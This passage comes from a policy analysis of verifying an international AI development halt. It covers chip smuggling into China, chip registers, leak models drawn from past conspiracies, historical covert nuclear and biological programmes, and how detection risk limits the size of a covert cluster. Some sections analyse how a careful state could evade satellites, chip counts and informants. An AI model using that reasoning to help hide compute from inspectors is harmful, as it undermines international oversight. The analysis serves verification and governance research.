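Koopmanschap and Barten treat their figure of a million H100-equivalents as a rough upper bound on the largest hidden cluster. For a single site, the physical signatures already set a much tighter bound. At the rates given earlier, a million H100-equivalents would draw between 850 and 1,300 megawatts, about as much as the largest AI data centre in the world. The count is more useful as a limit on what a covert programme owns across all its sites, but that limit is very loose. A million H100-equivalents working together would pass even the most permissive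 proposed ceiling, 10^27 FLOP, in a little over three weeks. To hold a programme to 10,000 H100-equivalents by counting alone, enforcers would have to account for 99.95% of the 20.2 million.

### What smuggling into China shows

The United States has restricted sales of advanced AI chips to China since October 2022, and evasion of those restrictions is the best available evidence on how many chips can go missing. Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) estimates that smugglers had moved 660,000 H100-equivalents into China by the end of 2025, with a 90% range of 290,000 to 1.6 million. The middle figure is about 3% of the world's AI computing power and a third of China's, and is more than xAI owned at the time.

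Epoch estimates the number of smuggled chips in two ways. The first adds up the diversions that prosecutors and journalists have alleged, about 282,000 H100-equivalents, then corrects for allegations that may be wrong and for smuggling that nobody noticed. The second starts from the Chinese resale market, where reporters have counted between 70 and 100 sellers, and multiplies the number of sellers by the number of chips each might handle in a year, from about 200 to 12,000. The first method gives a median of 530,000 and the second a median of 700,000.

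The agreement between the first two estimates is weaker support than it looks. Two cases make up about 90% of the alleged diversions. Epoch assumes that a median of 25% of smuggling comes to light, with a range of 10% to 80% (its notes give 60% as the upper end), guided partly by detection rates for tax evasion and corporate fraud. The resale figures are based partly on a report from CNAS (2025), a Washington think tank, which put smuggling in 2024 at around 140,000 chips, with a range of 10,000 to several hundred thousand. A third estimate, by the analyst Aqib Zakaria, gives 452,000 H100-equivalents in total and also builds on the CNAS figure, so the published numbers are not independent of one another.

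Trade statistics provide a separate check. China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, while Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of exports to China. Two countries' figures can disagree for innocent reasons, but Epoch finds the gap consistent with more than $3 billion of smuggled chips. In March 2025, the United States asked Malaysia to monitor every shipment of Nvidia chips (Fortune, 2025). The trade figures combine both years, so they can't show whether that helped. C4ADS (2026), a nonprofit that investigates illicit networks, found further diverted chips in six months of government records and thinks its tally is almost certainly too low.

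One of the two largest cases was found by subtracting the chips counted from the chips acquired, as an agreement would do. Megaspeed, a Singaporean cloud company, had imported at least 136,000 Nvidia chips by November 2025, but Nvidia found only about 86,000 when it catalogued the company's sites. The missing 50,000 chips amount to about 111,000 H100-equivalents. Nobody has proved that they went to China, and Epoch treats the case as uncertain.

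Stocktakes don't always work. An order worth $120 million was big enough to trigger a compulsory visit by Nvidia staff, yet Epoch, which leaves out attempts known to have failed, counts the order's 2,400 chips as diverted. Insiders may also help smugglers. According to China Economic Review's *Nvidia employees charged with smuggling chips to China* (2026), prosecutors in Taiwan charged nine people in August 2026 in a case involving 130 servers containing Nvidia's B300 chips, and described a senior Nvidia manager as the central figure.

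Discovery can also come late. The Straits Times' *Man charged by US with illegally shipping Nvidia chips to China* reports an arrest in October 2026 over $300 million of servers that were allegedly shipped from the United States through Malaysia and Singapore in 2023 and 2024 with false paperwork. Charges may come some time after discovery, though. In the largest case, prosecutors accuse employees of the server maker Super Micro of diverting $2.5 billion of hardware, and American officials had put shipments to the buyer on hold long before the indictment. Still, a delay in discovery of even a few months would be serious under a strict ceiling, because a covert programme could exceed it within days.

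Nvidia disputes that chip smuggling is a significant problem. Its spokesman, quoted in Maruccia (2025), *Federal authorities take down criminal network smuggling Nvidia GPUs to China*, called building a data centre from smuggled chips extremely difficult and noted that the company offers no repairs for restricted products. Nvidia has an interest in playing the problem down, and the size of the resale market suggests that buyers can use the chips despite these difficulties. The lack of repairs probably does matter, though, because large training runs break down so often.

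It is hard to judge how far this evidence applies to a halt. Export controls are a weak form of chip accounting because they rely on what buyers declare, and the chips that prosecutors say passed through Malaysia and Singapore needed no licence to be shipped there. Inspectors with a register of every chip should do better. But the smugglers were mostly businesses seeking a profit, and a state would have more money and its own customs service. Reporters could also find and count the sellers because reselling the chips is legal in China, whereas a covert programme would not advertise. The evidence does establish that far more than 10,000 H100-equivalents can go missing from the records within two years. Many of the known sellers dealt in dozens or hundreds of chips at a time, however, so it doesn't establish that one developer could bring that many together unnoticed.

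It also lends some support to Koopmanschap and Barten's guess. Epoch assumes that smuggled chips came mainly from server assemblers and smaller cloud companies, so the 3.36 million chips in the "other" group should include them. If the estimate of 660,000 smuggled chips is about right, smuggling alone would explain two thirds of the million chips that are unaccounted for.

### Chips from before an agreement and chips made after it

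All of these chips moved before any halt existed. They would be part of a covert programme's starting stock, along with chips that an owner bought lawfully and then failed to declare. A government that expected a halt could also set hardware aside during negotiations, while buying it was still legal. The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, estimates that 0.1% to 1.4% of the world's computing could be diverted, which is 20,000 to 280,000 H100-equivalents based on Epoch's total.

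Enforcers get one good opportunity to find this stock, when the agreement begins and every owner has to declare their chips. They can then compare each declaration with the manufacturers' sales records, as Nvidia's survey did for Megaspeed. Any chips they miss will stay unmonitored until a search or an informant reveals them, because monitoring new production doesn't detect existing chips. If the world's stock of computing power more than doubles in a year, starting the agreement a year later will more than double the amount enforcers miss, assuming they miss the same percentage.

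Chips made after the start are easier to manage. Koopmanschap and Barten propose that enforcers follow each one from the factory through testing and packaging to a monitored site, refuse transfers to anyone outside the system, and shut down any plant they cannot track. If tracking failed altogether, governments could stop production, since there are so few plants to close. A hidden developer would then be unable to replace its ageing chips.

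Koopmanschap and Barten regard this as sufficient today and think it would still work under much stricter limits, because enforcers track each chip and so don't depend on a site being large. Small losses would still add up. If factories kept making 20 million H100-equivalents a year and one in a thousand disappeared on the way to its monitored site, covert developers would gain 20,000 a year, twice the size at which physical searches become unreliable.

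### Could a state build a secret chip factory?

Koopmanschap and Barten argue that a developer cut off from new chips could not yet make its own in secret, because a plant able to produce leading AI chips is too large and complex to hide. They expect that to hold for some years. Secret factories become more feasible if algorithms improve enough for simpler chips to suffice. Even then, they argue, the factory would be bigger and easier to spot than the data centre it supplied, so enforcers would lose the ability to detect hidden data centres before they lost the ability to detect hidden factories.

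The argument about secret chip factories rests mostly on the equipment, because it includes no estimate of a factory's power use or floor area. That seems a solid basis for the most advanced chips. ASML sells only a few dozen EUV machines a year, and each is about the size of a bus and needs regular servicing by the company. The basis is less solid for chips a generation or two behind. The Chinese manufacturer SMIC has made Huawei's Ascend AI chips on older lithography machines, which are far more widespread. Even so, a secret plant would need specialised machines from many suppliers, engineers with scarce experience, and a supply of high-bandwidth memory. Undeclared output from a known factory looks like the more realistic danger.

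### When the state keeps the records

The main objection to relying on the count of missing chips is that the Chinese government could falsify it for chips that SMIC makes for Huawei. The government could control both the production figures and the list of customers, so it could report fewer chips than the factories made and keep the rest. The count works for Nvidia's chips because American, Taiwanese and South Korean firms hold the records, which a covert Chinese programme could not alter.

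Outsiders can bound the error in such figures in several ways. Foreign toolmakers know which machines they have delivered, and the machines cap the number of wafers a factory can process. The supply of memory also limits production. Epoch estimates that Huawei will produce less than 4% as much AI computing as Nvidia in 2026, and that without foreign memory its share could be around 1% by 2028. Analysts can also add up the capacity of the sites where the chips are installed. Epoch has estimated that Huawei's data centre at Horinger in Inner Mongolia has a capacity of roughly 77,000 H100-equivalents, or 7% of that of Colossus 2.

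These checks give a wide range for China. The Hudson Institute, an American think tank, cites an estimate by the Institute for Progress that Huawei will make the equivalent of 62,000 to 160,000 Nvidia B300 chips in 2026. A B300 is equivalent to somewhat more than two H100s, so the high and low estimates differ by more than 200,000 H100-equivalents. Imported machines show how many wafers a factory could process, but not how many it processed, how many of the resulting chips worked, or how much capacity went to phones. China's dependence on foreign memory will also be a weaker check if its own memory makers catch up.

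China could not secretly make AI chips on anything near the scale of the open industry, and if it reported only half of its output, the figure would probably conflict with what outsiders know about its machines and memory. But a programme of 10,000 H100-equivalents would need only about 3 to 7% of Huawei's output for 2026, far less than the uncertainty in any outside estimate. Inspectors would have to be inside the factories to notice an amount that small, counting the wafers going in, the chips coming out and the rejects. Of the eight proposals that Koopmanschap and Barten compare, seven include a register of chip locations and six would track production, but only three provide for inspecting the factories.

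## Staff, leaks and the record of past secret programmes

Someone who has worked on a covert programme can tell inspectors where it is and what it does. Information from one such person would be enough for an inspector to pick the right building from hundreds of factories with similar power use.

A hidden cluster of any size needs many people besides researchers. According to *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, those who would know about it include the engineers who train the models, the officials who ordered the work, the crews who build and maintain the data centre, its guards, its chip and electricity suppliers, and the clerks who handle contracts and payments. The technical staff alone can run to hundreds. OpenAI credited 287 people on GPT-4, Meta 529 on Llama 3, and Google DeepMind 1,254 on Gemini. These lists probably omit most of the people who built and ran the data centres.

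Any member of a covert programme's staff might talk, on purpose or by accident, or defect, or accept an offer from a foreign intelligence service. People can also give a programme away by disappearing from public view. In 1942 the Soviet physicist Georgy Flerov noticed that American journals had stopped publishing on nuclear fission and that leading researchers in the field had gone quiet. He wrote to Stalin that the Americans must be working on a bomb. The community of AI researchers to watch is similarly small. Scher (2026), in *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research*, considers tens of thousands a reasonable estimate of the number of researchers who matter to frontier development.

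The number of people who know about a covert programme grows more slowly than its hardware. Ten times as many chips need more technicians and electricians, but probably not ten times as many researchers or officials. Shrinking a programme to hide its heat and power draw therefore reduces the risk of a leak by a smaller proportion than it reduces the hardware. Splitting the chips among several buildings may raise that risk, because each building needs its own builders and technicians. *Speculating on Secret Intelligence Explosions* argues that AI systems that replace research staff would lower it.

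### A simple model of leaks

Suppose that n people know about a programme, and that each has the same small chance r of exposing it in any year, regardless of what the others do. Over t years the expected number of exposures is n × r × t, and the probability of at least one is

P = 1 − exp(−n × r × t)

The model comes from *On the Viability of Conspiratorial Beliefs* (Grimes, 2016). Grimes, a physicist, wanted to know how long a faked moon landing or a suppressed cancer cure could have stayed secret. He estimated r from three American scandals that insiders exposed, assuming that the chance of exposure had reached at least 50% by the time each was exposed. The estimate was about 4 in a million per person per year for the National Security Agency's PRISM surveillance programme, which involved up to 30,000 people over six years. It was nearly the same for the Tuskegee syphilis study, in which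 government doctors left infected men untreated. For a scandal over faulty forensic work at the FBI, which involved 500 people over six years, it was 2.45 in 10,000, about 60 times as high as for PRISM.

If 1,000 people know about a covert programme that has to stay hidden for three years, n × r × t is 0.012 at the lower rate and the chance of exposure is about 1%. At the higher rate, the product is 0.74 and the chance is 52%. With 100 people, the chances fall to 0.1% and 7%. The model's estimate of the risk for a staff of 1,000 therefore ranges from slight to more than even, depending on which scandal the programme resembles.

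Grimes acknowledges several weaknesses in his estimates of r. He used only conspiracies that came to light, which makes leaks look more common than they are. He also deliberately overcounted the people involved, which lowers the estimated rate. For PRISM, he used the agency's entire staff, most of whom presumably knew nothing about it. He thinks the second error is larger than the first, but has no data on unexposed conspiracies to check this. His rates also cover only leaks by insiders, so discovery by outsiders is an additional risk.

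The mathematics also has problems, though they matter less here. Grimes writes the yearly risk as 1 − (1 − r)^n, which is almost the same as n × r for small groups but can never exceed one. For the 411,000 people NASA employed in 1965, his version takes 3.7 years to reach a 95% chance of exposure, while n × r takes 1.8. His 2016 formula also makes the total chance of exposure fall when the group shrinks over time, which is impossible because an exposed secret cannot become secret again. Grimes (2021), in *Medical disinformation and the unviable nature of COVID-19 conspiracy theories*, avoids this by adding up the risk year by year. For a covert AI programme, n should include everyone who has ever known, since a builder who left two years ago can still describe the building.

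The assumption that one leak is enough is more doubtful. The Manhattan Project, which built the first atomic bombs, investigated more than 1,500 cases of loose talk or leaked information from September 1943 onwards, according to its own internal history. If the workforce averaged 100,000 over the following three years, that is about 5 leaks per 1,000 people per year, or twenty times Grimes's higher rate. Hardly any of these leaks told the enemy anything useful. So r has to be the rate of leaks to someone who believes the story and can act on it, which are much rarer than loose talk. Investigators may not believe a lone informant, but the account is more persuasive if they can compare it with archived satellite images or missing chips.

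A single r also leaves out differences between people. All three of Grimes's cases come from a country with a free press and courts that sometimes protect informants. A state that monitors its staff and can punish their families should expect a lower rate. But Scher and colleagues point out that people working on a secret AI project may be frightened of what they are building, which would give them a reason to speak that most of Grimes's conspirators lacked.

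### What verification proposals expect from insiders

Proposals for policing an AI agreement try to raise r. Scher catalogues 28 ways to check compliance with limits on AI research and judges that whistleblowers and ordinary intelligence gathering would probably be the most effective against covert projects. Scher and Thiergart also expect whistleblower programmes and interviews to work, and rate both as highly feasible within a year because neither needs new technology. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* also describes these methods as simple and well established, but lists their effectiveness as unclear because it depends on how many people are involved, how loyal they are and how well they lie.

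The usual model for rewards is the US Securities and Exchange Commission, which pays informants 10 to 30% of the penalties it collects with their help. Scher reports that it has paid out more than $2 billion since 2010. This scheme would be hard to apply to a state-run project because the Commission funds its rewards from fines on companies, and a government caught cheating is unlikely to pay a fine. The other members would have to fund the rewards themselves. An informant inside a hostile state also needs a way out more than money, so several proposals offer asylum, which Scher would extend to the informant's family.

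Employees also need a safe way to contact inspectors, and encrypted messages are little help if the state can watch their computers and offices. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* suggests that each government regularly send relevant employees to a building that the inspectors control. Everyone would stay for the same length of time, so that nobody could tell who had spoken. Inspectors could also show employees the official declarations about their work and ask whether they were true. An employee who had never heard of a violation might still notice a false statement.

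These visits would suit companies and laboratories inspectors already know about, but a government would not send the staff of a hidden site. Inspectors could look for gaps by comparing the list of visitors with publication records and social media, and impostors among the visitors could become informants. But a small, carefully chosen group that had never published might not appear on any list.

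Tracking researchers is meant to close that gap. Scher and Thiergart estimate that hundreds to thousands of people have the skills to contribute to frontier AI, chip design or chip manufacture, and propose checking that they are not working on covert national projects. They rate this too as highly feasible within a year. The method would probably work best on well-known people who changed jobs after an agreement began. It would work less well on recent graduates or researchers who had worked for a military laboratory all along. Scher adds that intelligence agencies could watch for unusual hiring and chip rentals, and for research published by people who oppose the rules.

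Interviews have had one hard test outside AI, in Iraq. In November 2002 the UN Security Council gave weapons inspectors the right to interview Iraqis in private and to take them and their families abroad for the interviews. Few scientists agreed to speak without an official or a tape recorder present, and the inspectors never interviewed one abroad. The scientists may have feared reprisals, or they may have had little to confess because the weapons programmes had largely ended years before.

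The Iraqi case also shows that informants can give false information. An engineer code-named Curveball, who had sought asylum in Germany, described mobile laboratories for making biological weapons, and the United States relied on his account when it made its case for war in 2003. He later admitted that he had made the laboratories up. Offers of money and asylum give other people a reason to invent allegations. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* proposes paying only for allegations that inspectors can confirm independently, which deters fraud but delays payment to honest informants.

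Better lie detection might help tell them apart, but the proposals differ on whether to pursue it. Scher would fund research into it, while acknowledging that scientists have not shown polygraphs to be reliable for screening staff. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* declines to recommend developing better technology because governments could abuse it.

Nobody has tried any of these schemes against a covert AI programme, and even some of the precedents are untested. The Chemical Weapons Convention allows members to demand a short-notice inspection anywhere in another member's territory, but no member has ever used that right. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (Barnett and Scher, 2025) lists the size of the risk from secret AI projects, and how governments could detect them, as open research questions.

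### Six secret weapons programmes

The closest evidence comes from programmes to make nuclear and biological weapons. The table shows how long it took the outside world or a rival government to find out about each one.

| Programme | Size | Time before outsiders knew | What gave it away |
|---|---|---|---|
| Manhattan Project, United States, from 1942 | nearly 130,000 workers at its peak | Soviet Union: almost none. Germany and Japan: three years, until Hiroshima | spies inside the project |
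| Soviet biological weapons, expanded from 1973 | tens of thousands, perhaps 60,000 | about 16 years before the West grasped its scale | a senior scientist's defection |
| Iraq's secret uranium enrichment, from about 1981 | at least 7,000 staff | about 10 years | a defector and inspections after the 1991 war |
| Natanz enrichment plant, Iran, from about 2000 | halls for some 50,000 centrifuges | about 2 years, but 17 for the secret work behind it | an announcement by an exile group |
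| Fordow enrichment plant, Iran, from about 2006 | room for some 3,000 centrifuges | up to 3 years before it became public | Western intelligence, by undisclosed means |
| Al-Kibar reactor, Syria, from about 2001 | one reactor of about 25 megawatts of heat | about 6 years | photographs from inside the building |

The Manhattan Project figure comes from the US Army's official history by Vincent Jones. The project stayed secret from Germany and Japan, but not from the Soviet Union, an ally that had several intelligence sources inside the British and American work, including the physicist Klaus Fuchs. Germany and Japan had no sources of comparable value. The Soviet government did not tell anyone else, so one foreign state can know about a programme that remains secret from everyone trying to enforce a rule.

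The Soviet Union joined the 1972 treaty banning biological weapons and then enlarged its own programme behind a civilian pharmaceutical organisation. In 1979 anthrax escaped from a military plant in Sverdlovsk and killed at least 60 people. American officials suspected what had happened, but the Soviet government blamed contaminated meat, and some Western scientists found that plausible. The accident alone did not reveal the scale of the programme, which became clear only after Vladimir Pasechnik, who ran one of the institutes, defected to Britain in 1989, as Milton Leitenberg and Raymond Zilinskas recount in their history of the programme.

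Throughout the 1980s, inspectors from the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), the UN body that checks civilian nuclear programmes, regularly visited Iraq's Tuwaitha research centre. They checked the material Iraq had declared and found no violation, while scientists at the same centre worked on enriching uranium. American planners had two nuclear targets on their list when the 1991 air campaign began, according to the US Air Force's survey of the war. Inspectors later found more than twenty nuclear sites. Their breakthrough came after an Iraqi engineer described the enrichment equipment to American forces and an inspection team photographed lorries carrying it away.

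In the later cases, people and sensors both contributed to detection, and it is not always clear which came first. Satellites had photographed the building at al-Kibar before American analysts knew what it was for. In 2007 Israel obtained photographs from inside the building that showed it was a reactor. The exile group that named Natanz in 2002 may have got the information from a foreign intelligence service. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* notes that the IAEA has often learned of violations from national agencies rather than from its own work, which fits the Iraqi, Iranian and Syrian cases.

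Two of these programmes were large enough to test the leak model. If Iraq's enrichment effort averaged 3,500 people over ten years, Grimes's lower rate gives a 13% chance of exposure, so it is unsurprising that the effort stayed secret. At his higher rate, its chance of staying secret would be about 1 in 5,000. The Soviet programme had one decisive leak in 16 years. With an average of 30,000 people, that is a rate of about 2 in a million per person per year, half of Grimes's lower rate. These estimates are rough because the average staff numbers are guesses, but they suggest that the lower rate is the better guide for closed states. At that rate, the covert programme of 1,000 people would have about a 1% chance of exposure by insiders in three years.

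Even this probably overstates the danger to the developer, because the table contains only programmes that somebody found. South Africa built six nuclear weapons, dismantled them and then announced this in 1993. Foreign governments had suspected a programme, but without the announcement historians might still be arguing about it. There is also a bias in the other direction, because agencies keep some discoveries quiet, and public dates then make those programmes look better hidden than they were. Western governments had been watching Fordow for some time before they announced it in 2009.

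### How far the comparison with nuclear weapons holds

A nuclear programme leaves a physical trace that AI training does not. Under the 1987 treaty on intermediate-range missiles, inspectors measured neutrons to distinguish the banned Soviet SS-20 from the permitted SS-25, which had an identical first stage. Help Net Security's *Proving what a military AI model will do is the real problem* (2026) contrasts this with AI models, whose weights and code give no outward sign of how they will behave. The article is about military systems, but the contrast also applies to hidden data centres. After Israel bombed al-Kibar, Syria demolished the remains and cleared the site, but IAEA inspectors still found uranium particles there the following year. If a developer removed the chips from a building, inspectors would find a large power supply and cooling equipment that could have served many purposes.

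AI chips also have millions of lawful users. Mark Daley, in an essay for War on the Rocks (August 2026), places them between missile silos and biotechnology. Silos are large, fixed and hard to mistake for anything else. A fermenter can make beer, vaccines or biological weapons. A training cluster resembles a silo in its size and demand for power, but like a fermenter, it can be used for both permitted and forbidden work. By this comparison, the Soviet biological weapons programme, which was hidden inside a real industry, may be a better guide to covert AI programmes than the nuclear cases.

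A large power supply does not by itself reveal what a site is for. Power use looks like the enforcers' best advantage over past weapons inspectors, since a site with 10,000 H100-equivalents needs far more electricity than most weapons laboratories, but some nuclear programmes also used a great deal and still escaped notice. Iraq enriched uranium with huge electromagnets, and David Kay, who led several of the inspections, later wrote that a 150-megawatt substation supplied its plant at Tarmiya. That would be enough for about 115,000 H100s. Outsiders had seen the plant without recognising it. The same plant would probably be harder to hide today, because satellite coverage was much thinner in the 1980s and few analysts then expected Iraq to use such an old method.

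The chance of detection depends on inspection rules as well as technology. *Trust, but P(verify)*, an essay by Panda (2026) with James McKeon, distinguishes two kinds of nuclear verification that writers on AI tend to treat as one. The IAEA checks that a country's civilian nuclear material stays in civilian use. Arms control treaties let rival states check each other's weapons against agreed limits, sometimes with on-site inspectors and sometimes only remotely. Iraq, Iran and Syria were cases of the first kind. The Soviet programme broke a treaty that had no inspectors, and the Manhattan Project broke no treaty. None of the six cases shows how well a state can hide from a rival with broad negotiated inspection rights, which a strict AI agreement would provide.

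Daley, like Panda and McKeon, expects politics to limit inspection more than technology does. Panda and McKeon say politics has been the main obstacle throughout nuclear history. Daley's example is the failed attempt to ban all nuclear tests in 1963, when the Soviet Union offered three inspections a year and the United States wanted seven. Seismologists could not always tell an underground test from an earthquake, and how much doubt each government should accept was a political judgement. He adds that better analysis makes governments warier, because data collected to check compliance can be combined with hiring and publication records to reveal a rival's plans. Proposals to track researchers would face the same objection, since a list of who works where would help spies as well as inspectors.

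The largest difference between covert nuclear and AI programmes may be speed. The world learned of Natanz before Iran had enriched any uranium there, and Israel destroyed al-Kibar before it started operating. Discovery took two years in the first case and six in the second, but still came in time because building a bomb takes so long. A covert AI programme could exceed the strictest proposed ceiling within days. If it used an existing building and chips from before the agreement, it could finish a forbidden training run before any member of staff decided to talk.

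## How the risk of detection becomes a limit on size

A covert programme has to evade satellites, chip counts and informants for as long as it runs. Even if each channel has only a modest chance of exposing it in a given year, the combined chance can be high. Suppose, using invented figures, that the yearly chance of detection is 30% from satellites, 30% from chip counts and 20% from informants. If the channels are independent, the chance that all three miss the programme in a year is 0.7 × 0.7 × 0.8, or about 39%, so the chance that at least one detects it is about 61%. Over three years, the chance of staying hidden falls to about 6%, and the chance of detection rises to about 94%.

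### Why real channels add up to less

The 94% figure is too high for real programmes because one precaution often defeats several detection channels. A state that puts its chips inside a working factory hides them from satellites and has an innocent explanation for the electricity they use. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* lists six "largely independent" layers of verification, but three of them (whistleblower programmes, interviews and national intelligence) depend at least partly on people who know the secret. A state that employs few people and watches them closely weakens all three. The chances of detection in different years are not independent either, because a site that passed for a factory last year will probably pass for one this year.

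A second invented example shows how much this can matter. Suppose half of covert programmes are careless and half are careful. Each year, the three channels have chances of 55%, 55% and 35% of finding a careless programme, and 5% each of finding a careful one. The averages are still 30%, 30% and 20%, but the combined chance of finding a programme falls to 51% in one year and 68% in three. A developer who knows their programme is careful would expect only a 37% chance of discovery in three years. Since enforcers worry most about well-funded states, which can afford to be careful, 37% is a better guide than the first example's 94%.

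Some precautions avoid one channel of detection but increase exposure to another. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* gives the example of a developer who builds underwater to avoid satellites, but has to hire one of the few firms that know how to build there, whose staff might talk. It is unclear how these effects balance. Koopmanschap and Barten expect independent methods to find more in combination, but they think there is too little public information to estimate what intelligence agencies could achieve by using all their methods together.

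A state can also choose how to cheat. Instead of hiding a site, it might misuse chips in a data centre that inspectors already monitor. If the chance of detection were 61% for a hidden site and 20% for misuse, a sensible state would choose misuse, and the overall chance of detection would be 20%. Better satellites for finding hidden sites would not raise that figure. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* therefore judges a set of checks by its weakest part, while noting that a state might also cheat a little in several ways at once.

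### The developer's choice

A simple formula turns detection probability into a size limit. Let B be what the developer gains if the programme succeeds, P the probability that enforcers find it first, and L what the developer loses if they do. The expected value of the programme is

B × (1 − P) − L × P

and the developer picks the size that makes this largest. If every size gives a negative value, the developer does better not to start. The formula assumes that discovery ends the programme, so that the developer loses the benefit as well as paying the penalty.

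The table gives an invented example of a programme that needs three years. Benefits and losses are multiples of what the smallest programme would gain, and benefits are assumed to grow more slowly than size.

| Size | Yearly chance of detection | Chance over three years | Benefit (B) | Value if L = 5 | Value if L = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 H100e | 5% | 14% | 1 | 0.14 | 0.79 |
| 100,000 H100e | 25% | 58% | 3 | −1.63 | 0.98 |
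| 1,000,000 H100e | 80% | 99% | 6 | −4.91 | −0.45 |

With a severe penalty, the best size is 10,000 H100-equivalents, and larger programmes are worse than having no programme. With a mild penalty, the best size is 100,000. The sensors are the same in both cases, so the size limit depends on the penalty as much as on detection. If the penalty, L, rose above about 6, even the smallest programme would not be worth starting. Even with no penalty, a programme of a million H100-equivalents would be a poor choice, because it would almost certainly end before it delivered anything.

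The best size is sensitive to the inputs. If the penalty is mild but searchers improve their yearly chance of finding 100,000 H100-equivalents from 25% to 29%, the best size drops back to 10,000. If the penalty is severe but the developer expects 100,000 H100-equivalents to bring a benefit of 8 instead of 3, the best size rises to 100,000. Nobody knows any of these quantities to within a few percentage points, and the benefit, B, is the hardest to estimate because it depends on what a government believes advanced AI would do for it.

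Rearranging the formula shows that deterring a programme of a given size altogether requires a detection probability of B / (B + L). If the loss (L) is five times the benefit (B), a 17% chance of discovery is enough. If the loss is half the benefit, the chance must be 67%. Scher and Thiergart assume that a violating state might spend billions of dollars on its project and billions more on defeating verification. For such a state, a fine or a few years of moderate sanctions would be a small loss. They argue that verification and enforcement together should raise the cost of a violation by several orders of magnitude.

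Developers act on their own estimates of P and L, which may be wrong. Intelligence agencies keep their best methods secret, so a government could underestimate those methods, build too large a programme and lose it. Enforcers would then have caught a violator but failed to deter it. To deter violators, they would have to reveal enough of their capabilities to be believed, which would also help the next developer hide.

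### False alarms

Searchers usually start with a list of suspicious buildings, and its length depends on how many innocent ones resemble a data centre full of AI chips. If a test wrongly flagged 1% of innocent sites, it would produce about 10 false alarms among 1,000 large sites and about 300 among 30,000 small ones. These site counts fit the estimates already given for the world's data centres, but other buildings with a steady power load would make the real lists longer.

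If each group contained one covert site, and the test had a 90% chance of flagging it, a flagged large site would have about an 8% chance of being the covert one, compared with 0.3% for a flagged small site. The test is equally accurate for both groups, but a government could reasonably investigate every flagged large site and would struggle to justify investigating every flagged small one. A small programme is therefore safer both because it leaves weaker traces and because more innocent sites resemble it.

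Enforcers can shorten the list by investigating only the sites that at least two channels flag, but they will then miss more real programmes. Suppose they have three tests, each with a 1% false alarm rate. If they investigate every site that any test flags, they will investigate about 30 innocent large sites and 890 innocent small ones. If they wait for two tests to agree, they will usually investigate no innocent large sites and about nine small ones. But with the yearly chances of 30%, 30% and 20% from the start of this section, the chance that at least two channels find a real programme in a year is only 17%, compared with 61% for at least one. The list will also be this short only if the tests' errors are unrelated. A cryptocurrency mine has a flat power load and gives off heat day and night, so it would probably set off false alarms in both an electricity check and a thermal camera.

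### Suspicion, proof and response

In 1983 American satellites photographed a large radar that the Soviet Union was building near Krasnoyarsk in Siberia, where the 1972 treaty on anti-missile defences did not allow one. The Soviet government said the radar was for tracking spacecraft and did not admit the violation until 1989. The dispute was about what the radar was for, not whether it existed. The purpose of a hall full of computers would be harder to establish.

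*Verifying International Agreements on AI* suggests a series of increasingly burdensome steps for responding to ambiguous evidence. Enforcers would first ask for an explanation, perhaps through a standing commission of experts like those in earlier arms control treaties. They could then concentrate their inspectors and satellites on the suspect site, and later demand closer access than the rules normally allow. In an emergency, they could insist that the state switch off some or all of its AI data centres while they investigated. They could also impose part of a penalty before they had full proof, to stop a state from committing several doubtful violations that add up to a serious one.

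Switching off data centres would do less against a covert programme than against misuse of declared chips. Inspectors can confirm that known data centres have stopped, but a hidden one could carry on. The shutdown would mainly put pressure on the government, and it would be an expensive way to do so if the suspicion turned out to be mistaken.

Enforcers also need to know whom to blame. A company might have broken the rules without its government's knowledge, or a government might blame a company for a project the government ran itself. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* proposes requiring cloud providers and host governments to report violations, since they should notice violations before foreigners do. A failure to report would then suggest complicity. That inference seems fair for a site as large as a power station, but a government could honestly overlook a site that could be mistaken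 for a supermarket.

A developer has little to fear from a discovery that leads to nothing, so P in the formula should be the chance that someone finds the programme, proves it to those who must act, and gets them to act in time. In the invented example with the severe penalty, if only a third of discoveries lead to a response before the programme finishes, the values become 0.71 for 10,000 H100-equivalents, 1.46 for 100,000 and 2.36 for a million. The largest programme is then the developer's best choice, although the sensors and the penalty have not changed.

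Applying the same one-third to every size is probably too pessimistic. A huge site provides more evidence and would alarm rival governments more, so they would be more likely to act. Still, a weak response loosens the limit in this example far more than the tenfold cut in the penalty did.

### What inspections add and why states resist them

In a challenge inspection, inspectors visit a site of their choice at short notice. This can turn suspicion into proof because they see the machines themselves. Six of the eight proposals that Koopmanschap and Barten compare provide for such inspections, while Miotti's and Aguirre's do not.

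The chance that inspectors find a covert site depends on how many suspect sites they have to choose from. Suppose an AI agreement allowed either three or seven visits a year, the numbers at issue in the 1963 test-ban talks, and a country had 11 suspect large sites, one of them covert. Three random visits would find the covert site 27% of the time, and seven would find it 64% of the time. With 301 suspect small sites, one of them covert, the chances would be 1% and 2%. A modest quota could therefore help inspectors find a large covert site, but would hardly help them find a small one unless an informant had already narrowed the list.

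Even states that comply with an agreement have reasons to resist inspections. Daley's essay for War on the Rocks draws on work by the political scientists Andrew Coe and Jane Vaynman, who argue that arms control is rare because the access that reassures one state can expose the other's weaknesses. The problem is worst where permitted and forbidden work share a building, as they would in many data centres. An inspector who checked how a cluster was used could learn how fast a country can mobilise computing power, where its bottlenecks are and which sites support its military. False alarms add to the risk, because the host would risk its secrets at every building inspectors asked to see, and most of those buildings would contain no forbidden work.

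A refusal is therefore hard to interpret. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* notes that nuclear inspectors can presume a violation when a state will not cooperate. But a state with a classified network in the building would also refuse, so the presumption works only if members have accepted it beforehand. Daley suggests that members agree in advance on what counts as a serious breach and what its consequences are, and that inspectors get managed access, meaning visits with limits on what they see. He would also like monitoring equipment that reveals only whether a site complies, but considers it unproven against a determined state. Such equipment would help mainly at declared sites, since nobody would install it in a hidden one.

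### Where deterrence could fail

A government might accept discovery if it believes that advanced AI would give it a lasting advantage over its rivals, or that a rival is about to get one. B may then be so large that no realistic P deters it. Chip smuggling into China is a milder example. Known cases account for a large share of the chips that Epoch AI estimates smugglers had moved by the end of 2025, yet the trade continued. The resellers were breaking no Chinese law and had little to lose.

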